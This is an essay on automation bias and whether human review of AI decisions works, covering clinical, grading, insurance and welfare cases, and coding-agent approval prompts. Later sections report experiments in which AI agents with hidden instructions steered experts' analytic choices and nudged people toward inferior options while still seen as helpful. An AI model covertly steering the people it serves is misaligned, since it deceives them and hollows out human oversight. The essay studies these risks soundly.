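The anchoring result has the same weakness. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. A second estimate made without the AI would also tend to be closer to a good AI's prediction than chance would suggest, because both tend to be near the true value, so the 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. The experts gave the AI less weight when its prediction was worse than their own first estimate, but they did not disregard it.

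Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when rushed. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (*p* = 0.017) on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer).

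More experienced experts relied on the AI less, by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale from under five years' experience to over 15. Experts also relied on it more when they felt more confident in their AI-assisted answer. A reviewer's confidence may therefore come partly from having the AI, which makes it a poor guide to whether they have checked properly.

### Planted errors in diagnosis

Planting errors lets researchers choose when the AI is wrong. In the mammogram study that EDPS describes, the suggested category was right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

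| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. Some of the cases may have been so hard that the radiologists would have misread them anyway.

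Doctors who know how language models fail can also be misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

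Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set in which half were faulty scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all cases, so the loss on those with faulty recommendations was probably about twice as large.

The trial does not show how much of this loss was automation bias, because it had no group without AI. Doctors with the faulty set received bad advice on three cases, but they also missed the good advice that the other group received. A doctor who ignored the faulty recommendations and did as well as without AI might still have scored lower than one with good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong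 advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, so bad advice can do harm beyond the loss of good advice.

### The same wrong grade from a human and an AI

People also accept wrong advice from each other. To test whether they defer to machines in particular, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

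Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong. It was too harsh for work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own grade.

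Teachers corrected a proposed grade that was too harsh less when they were told it came from an AI than when they were told the same grade came from a colleague. Their own grades were off by an average of 1.58 points with the AI label and 1.38 points with the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

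Most of the uncorrected error had nothing to do with AI. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points, so even when the harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, teachers corrected only about half of the error. They did worse with lenient grades, ending up off by 1.93 points when the grade was labeled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labeled as an AI's. Teachers seem to have anchored on the proposed grade whatever its source, with the AI label having a smaller effect, and only for harsh grades.

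The effect of the label is harder to explain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. But teachers in their study rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios. The researchers also asked for these ratings only after the grading, when teachers may have been justifying what they had just done. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

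The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and no significant effect among the others. But the differences between these groups are uncertain, and years of teaching experience made no clear difference. The teachers had an unusually easy job, because they could see from the list which answers were right. Inattention is therefore a less convincing explanation here than in a cockpit, unless many teachers rushed through the survey without reading the list.

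### People also reject good advice

Human review designed only to counter automation bias may worsen the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. This is the tendency to reject or avoid an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, typically after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. For example, someone who has seen a navigation system choose one bad route may ignore it for weeks, yet still trust their own sense of direction after taking wrong turns.

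Several of the clinical experiments suggest that people rely too little on AI advice. In the knee study, radiologists rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. This is a mistake when both come from the same X-ray, because anything misleading in the image can cause errors in both.

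Experts may reject good advice more often than novices do. In the pathology study, more experienced people relied less on the AI whether its predictions were good or bad, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced staff may underuse accurate advice. They also cite an earlier study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. Experience probably protects people against a wrong prompt by giving them firmer opinions of their own. It doesn't necessarily help when no prompt comes, which may be why experienced pilots in Mosier's study were more prone to errors of omission.

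The timing of the advice may explain some of the conflict between these findings. The radiologists in the knee study answered before they saw the AI's advice, while those in the mammogram study saw it as they read the image. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### When does checking pay?

Accepting a machine's output without checking is not necessarily irrational. Nobody redoes a calculator's sums by hand. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the probability that the check catches the error, and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. If a reviewer corrects every error they catch, checking pays only if

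*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose an AI gets 2% of expense claims wrong, and each wrong decision costs £200. Checking a claim costs £4 of a reviewer's time and catches 60% of errors. The average check therefore saves 0.02 × 0.6 × £200 = £2.40, which is less than it costs, so a reviewer would do better to approve every claim unread than to check every one.

Checking only some claims would be better still. Suppose 900 are typed and 100 are handwritten, and the AI makes more mistakes with handwriting.

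| | AI error rate | Saving per check | Cost per check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 2% | £2.40 | £4 | No |
| Typed claims | 1% | £1.20 | £4 | No |
| Handwritten claims | 11% | £13.20 | £4 | Yes |

The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly changes 3% of the AI's correct outputs, and each of these mistakes loses the same £200. Checking typed claims then creates £5.94 of new losses for every £1.20 it saves, so it would lose money even if the checking itself were free. Checking handwritten claims still pays, because the saving falls only to £7.86.

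Neither Skitka's students nor the Greek teachers had much to lose from a mistake, so it may have been sensible for them to save effort. The students took part for course credit, and the teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, whatever grade they gave. But low stakes cannot explain why the teachers corrected the AI's harsh grades less than a colleague's, because the stakes were the same in both cases. The teachers also rated the AI as less able, so a belief that it made fewer mistakes doesn't explain the difference either.

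The most obvious problem with using the rule in real work is that reviewers seldom know *p*. They can learn it only by checking, and a short run without errors is weak evidence that *p* is low. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that its first 50 outputs contain no errors. The error rate can also change. The reviewer in the example may be right to stop checking typed claims today, but if a software update raises the AI's error rate on them from 1% to 5%, a check would save £6 on average and be worth making. A reviewer who had stopped checking them would not notice the change. It can therefore be worth checking a few typed claims at random to find out whether the AI has got worse, even if the average check costs more than it saves.

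A reviewer's chance of catching an error can also change. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, people who have got used to a reliable aid become worse at seeing its errors even when they look. A reviewer might then find no errors in a few checks because their attention has slipped, and conclude that the AI is excellent.

The rule also fails when the person who does the check is not the person harmed by the error. Suppose a wrong refusal of a handwritten claim costs the claimant £200, but causes the reviewer trouble worth only about £10 if the claimant complains. A check then saves the reviewer 0.11 × 0.6 × £10 = £0.66 and takes £4 worth of effort. It makes sense for the reviewer to approve the AI's refusals unread, although each check would save claimants an average of £13.20. Teaching this reviewer that AI makes mistakes would change nothing, because they may already know the exact error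 rate. A daily quota of cases would further discourage checking, because each check would also put the reviewer behind.

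## When does human review become a formality?

Reviewers have good reason to approve outputs unread when checking puts them behind schedule and they gain nothing by catching an error. Their employer usually sets these conditions by deciding how many cases they must finish, what appears on their screens and what happens to them if they disagree with the machine. Rubber-stamping can therefore be common even among skilled people who are not especially prone to automation bias.

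EDPS argues that organisations often wrongly assume, for example, that the people overseeing their systems have the authority to override an output, know when to do so, and can make up for a system that works badly. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, EDPS lists four things a reviewer needs: a way to change the output, enough information to judge it, the freedom to disagree with it, and a real intention to prevent harm. All four are necessary. An override button, for example, doesn't help a reviewer who can't see the evidence or whose manager forbids overrides.

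### Too little time

The time a review needs depends on the decision. In an example from the EDPS, a person can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. A short review can therefore be adequate, but some are too short for the reviewer to have considered the case at all.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The system, called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), identifies claims that don't meet certain requirements, and doctors then sign the denials. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, ProPublica cited documents showing that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months,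 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month. This would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but 1,000 hours at one minute per claim, and the longest month has only 744 hours. If the figures are right, the doctor cannot have read the files, so the doctor's signature made the denials no more likely to be correct. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong, because a denial can be correct even if nobody checks it.

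Cigna calls the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits that followed misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company says PxDx is a simple, industry-standard process for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and is not powered by AI or an algorithm. A doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple list as easily as a neural network's, so it matters little whether PxDx counts as AI. The low cost of the treatments is a better defence, because a careful check might cost more than the claim is worth. But that is a reason to automate the denials openly, and the plaintiffs say Cigna led customers to believe it would assess their claims individually.

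No court has decided who is right. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the main lawsuit go ahead. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but gave the plaintiffs a chance to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). A court order set the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

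### Targets that reward agreement

Reviewers with enough time may still have reasons to agree with the machine. One alleged example comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, a large insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital and uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long those in skilled nursing facilities will need to stay. The tool compares each patient with about six million others in a database.

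*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lawsuit over this tool. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care.

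According to internal documents obtained by the health news site STAT, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a projection of 20 days would leave less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average, staff who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten another's. Either way, the target gave employees a reason to match the projection even when it was wrong.

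UnitedHealth gives a very different account. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether Medicare covers a patient's care, they pass the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict. The tool helps staff and families plan for the patient's return home. It also helps coordinators choose when to review a stay, but they make the final choice.

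The tool could affect decisions even if this account is accurate. A shorter projection might lead a coordinator to schedule an earlier review, and coverage can end at any review. The medical director may then judge the case conscientiously, but sooner than they would have without the shorter projection.

In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool (*Order*, 2026). These records may show whether employees were penalized for disagreeing with nH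 Predict. The order does not settle whether the company used the tool to decide coverage. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Was the machine to blame for the denials?

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. News stories often report the 90% as the tool's error rate, but it covers only the denials that patients appealed. If 10,000 patients received a denial, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody would have rechecked the other 9,980 cases, so the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely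 too high.

Government inspectors have published similar figures for the whole company, using data from June 2024. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cites their finding that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. The company also denied 66% of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation facilities, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers.

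Neither figure is good evidence against nH Predict. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, and that care coordinators stopped using it for admission decisions in May 2023. If that is true, something else caused these denials. The reversals suggest that the first decisions were often poor, whatever produced them, although some patients may have won by sending in new evidence.

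*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. It also describes a model, tested in early 2021, that made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, in which case the model improved the reviews. But insurers also save money when they deny care. CVS, another insurer in the investigation, calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient care. An insurer that saves this much from denials has little reason to encourage its reviewers to question them.

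### Nothing to check the output against

A reviewer who sees only a score or a recommendation can't tell whether it is right. Review can also fail when the AI selects the information used to check its output. *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI's shortlist. The recruiter can reject a weak candidate on the list but will not notice a strong one the AI left off. Similarly, if an AI summarises a benefit claim and recommends refusing it, someone who reads only the summary can check whether the recommendation follows from it, but not whether the summary is accurate.

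Reviewers may also see all the relevant information without knowing what to do with it. Courts in Spain's Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. EDPS reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how much weight to give them. They sometimes followed the tool's recommendations without evaluating them critically.

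### No permission to disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on information such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the result but rarely did.

The low override rate alone does not show that the advisers were rubber-stamping, because the algorithm might have been right. But conditions in the offices make it less convincing that accuracy explains the low rate. According to EDPS, advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override a result, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The offices no longer use the algorithm.

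EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, but this figure is harder to interpret without similar details about how the officers worked.

Expertise doesn't help reviewers who lack authority. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

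Even reviewers with full authority to reject an AI's output may avoid doing so if disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Suppose an official has to decide 40 cases in an eight-hour day, which allows 12 minutes for each. Accepting the AI's output takes one click, but rejecting it requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes. Each rejection therefore uses all 12 minutes for that case and 8 of the 12 for the next, not counting the time needed to read the file.

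Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. Officials can blame the AI for a mistake they made by following it, but not for one they made by overriding it. The EDPS notes that this fear can stop people from overriding a system, particularly if its recommendation might later prove correct. Extra hurdles don't always make review a formality, however. Staff at the American child-welfare hotline overrode mistaken risk scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

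### When errors are rare

Even a well-run review may do little good if the AI is seldom wrong. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review then changes the accuracy of the final decisions by

*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but also changes 2% of its right outputs to wrong ones. Accuracy changes by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.02 = −0.0096, falling from 98% to about 97%. The reviewer would get more decisions right by approving every output without reading it.

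The same reviewer would be valuable with a worse AI. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| AI error rate | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 160 | +840 |
| 10% | 500 | 180 | +320 |
| 4% | 200 | 192 | +8 |
| 2% | 100 | 196 | −96 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 199 | −174 |

Human review that is useful when an organisation introduces it could therefore become harmful as the AI improves, even if the reviewers work exactly as before. If the AI's error rate were 2%, about two-thirds of the overrides would be mistakes. A manager who noticed this might reasonably tell staff to override less, and the review would then become a formality.

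In practice, reviewers are unlikely to work exactly as before. If someone checks 50 cases a day, an AI with a 2% error rate gives them about one error a day to find. At 0.1%, they would see about one every 20 working days. EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare, so *d* may fall as *e* falls. Eric Brandwine, a security engineer at Amazon, says people who repeatedly approve the actions of AI agents start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine's remark is an observation, not an experimental result, and Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit commercially if customers stopped requiring human approval.

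### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the AI has recommended refusing 10,000 applications for nursing care, 200 of them wrongly, and the same reviewer checks them all. The reviewer corrects 100 of the wrongful refusals but also approves 196 applications that do not qualify. This lowers accuracy. But the review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about twice as bad as an unjustified approval, and it may be far worse than that for someone who needs nursing care.

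Review can also prevent errors before they reach the reviewer. A fraudster may not submit a false claim if a person might read it, and an engineer may test a system more carefully if colleagues will see its mistakes. This deterrence would lower *e*, but the override figures would not show it.

EDPS also warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect reviewers to catch any problems. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments and sometimes suggested unsafe ones. IBM relied on oncologists to notice, but many of them lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. In such cases, having a reviewer can make the AI worse without improving the final decisions.

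Finally, an average error rate can hide sudden failures. If a faulty update raises the error rate from 2% to 20% for a week, the reviewer in the table goes from doing slight harm to preventing hundreds of mistakes. An organisation that had dropped the review because of its average performance would not have had this protection that week.

### No reviewer at all

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, failed instead because it had largely removed human checking. It compared tax records with the income that people on benefits had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency. When the two did not match, it often issued a debt notice without adequate human oversight.

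Some employees were still formally responsible for validating the notices. But EDPS reports that many processed notices without properly reviewing them, partly because of targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. Adding reviewers under the same targets would therefore have achieved little.

Michigan's unemployment system supports the same conclusion, since 44% of the fraud accusations that a human had reviewed were still wrong.

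### The moral crumple zone

When an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, the person who approved it is the easiest to blame. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the blame for a failure, even if they had little power to prevent it. The term also describes the captain of the USS John S. McCain.

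Human review can become a formality because of how automation divides work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because a computer does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the computer is doing it properly. She called this "an impossible task". The person also has to take over when the computer fails, which is usually when the work is hardest. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had relied on automation and were not well prepared to fly by hand when it failed. In a passage quoted by EDPS, Elish says that people respond poorly when they have to step into an emergency at the last minute.

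Sometimes the person is partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that the distraction kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber's system did not do enough to make sure drivers paid attention. Blaming only the driver would have left that weakness in the system.

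The same applies to office work. A doctor who signs thousands of denials unread has more control than a pilot in a sudden emergency, because the doctor could refuse to sign. But if the employer set a pace that made reading impossible, disciplining the doctor would only lead to someone else signing at the same speed. EDPS recommends that investigators examine the system's design and procedures, not only why the person on duty didn't stop the failure. According to Hembree, IBM has gone further and warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering".

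One reply is that a named official still helps people affected by a decision, even if the official had little influence over it. Someone who has lost a benefit can write to the official, explain circumstances missing from the system's data and ask for reasons. This is the weaker of the two arguments about respect that Crootof and colleagues discuss. It is a good argument if the official can reopen the case, but otherwise the claimant has someone to complain to without a better chance of a fair decision.

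Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed only about 12% of those denials, but they won more than 80% of the appeals. For the remaining denials, roughly 2.8 million, the first decision was final, so it mattered a great deal whether anyone had really reviewed it.

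## Can people still check the AI once it does most of the work?

Even a reviewer with enough time, training and authority can miss something important if the AI has already selected the material to review. An AI agent can search the files, choose which facts to report, set out the options and draft the decision. The reviewer then sees the finished work, with few signs of what the agent could have done differently.

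*The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) describes a workshop where staff checked the sources behind an answer from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The answer seemed sound because the sources existed, but the staff didn't check whether the sources were up to date, and they were not. Omissions are even harder to spot. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to review the literature and needs to know whether it overlooked conflicting evidence. The surest way to find out is to search the literature again, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

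### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A minister who signs whatever the department drafts has formal authority, but the officials who write the drafts have most of the real authority.

In a simplified version of their model, a boss has to choose a project, and a blind choice would be worse than doing nothing. The boss finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and a subordinate finds out which one they themselves prefer with probability *e*. If the boss knows, the boss decides. If only the subordinate knows, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are similar enough. The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability

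(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose an official works out the answer independently in 20% of cases, and an AI has an answer in 95%. The AI then decides 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of cases, although the official signs all of them.

The model also explains why a good subordinate gets little supervision. If the subordinate's proposal is also the best one for the boss with probability α, the boss ends up with the best project with probability *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α. Raising *E* by ten percentage points raises this probability by 10 × (1 − *e*α) points. With α at 0.9, the gain is 5.5 points if *e* is 0.5, but only about 1.5 points if *e* is 0.95. It can therefore be reasonable to leave most decisions to a good AI. But the boss in the model knows α, while a reviewer who rarely looks at a case without the AI can't easily estimate it.

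### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment on how much real authority experts keep when they work with an AI agent. Anthropic summarises it in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse invented data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to assess whether the cooperative's advisory service had made farms more productive, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% but hadn't defined productivity.

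The analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. A virtual coin toss for each choice decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or concealing unfavourable results, and to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives the result for each choice.

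| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time, or compare levels and adjust for differences between farms | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only farms that had joined the service, or all members | 81% |

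Overall, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some would have chosen that option anyway, so the researchers also estimated how much the agent's preference changed the choice. They estimated a shift of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), which is the difference between analysts picking an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the other one.

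KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, so the analyst usually had no stated position to defend. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the 38 cases where the analyst gave a view first, the analyst switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then dropped part of the plan when the agent recommended something else.

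The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. The registered estimate was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). However, each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An official who thought hard about the last step but accepted the agent's earlier suggestions would therefore have had much less control than it seemed.

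### Did the analysts notice?

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversation with the agent. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the rest, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 73.

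Despite these figures, the analysts may have known where their opinions came from. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and they could answer with a good argument without saying who had thought of it. They also remembered most of their choices correctly. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Either way, someone who read only the analysts' written reasons would usually not have learned that those reasons came from the agent.

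### What is wrong with following a defensible suggestion?

Both options were reasonable, so an analyst who followed the agent did not make a mistake. Measures of overreliance don't apply here because they require a right answer. A reviewer looking for errors would have found nothing to correct.

The harm, if there is one, is that teams' choices become less independent. Suppose five teams each choose between two equally good ways of measuring productivity. If each team tosses a coin, all five will agree about 6% of the time, so agreement would be surprising. If all five use an agent that prefers the first measure, and each team follows the agent's preference 86% of the time, all five will agree about 47% of the time. Someone who didn't know about the agent might take their agreement as strong evidence that the first measure is better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers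 warn of such a "false consensus".

The 86% in this example is probably too high for ordinary use, because the hidden instructions made the agent argue for one side. But an agent without these instructions still had preferences, and picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. The experiment doesn't show how strongly such an agent would push its preferences, or how often people would accept them.

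The analysts also knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent, but a sample of 50 could reveal only large differences. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026) adds in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral. Lasser suspects that people are harder to sway when they care about the outcome or the AI contradicts their biases.

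People working without an agent also have preferences, which can affect their results. In an earlier project, many teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policy, and the researchers' own beliefs about immigration were a major cause of the differences between their results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) returned to that project and found that telling two coding agents to hold an anti-immigration belief barely moved their average estimate, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. An agent told what to believe may therefore do a less slanted analysis than a person who believes it. In the farming experiment, however, Claude Code was told to argue for particular options.

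It's also unclear whether the analysts would have done better alone. Eleven others chose to do the farming task without AI, and six of them made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. Because they selected themselves, the comparison doesn't prove that the agent prevented errors, but an organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence might well end up with worse analysis.

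The concern is more serious when the AI favours a bad option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated the options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and some of these also used known influence tactics. Both kinds raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option, roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called the adviser helpful when it had only the hidden instruction and 79% did when it also used influence tactics, compared with 98% for a neutral adviser. A reviewer's impression that the AI was helpful is therefore a poor safeguard against being misled.

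### Approval prompts

Coding agents can also edit files and run commands on a person's computer, and many ask for permission before certain actions. An approval prompt is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Much of what we know about overseeing agents comes from programming. It accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic recorded through its public interface for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

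People approve nearly all of these prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

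An experiment with planted dangerous commands gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

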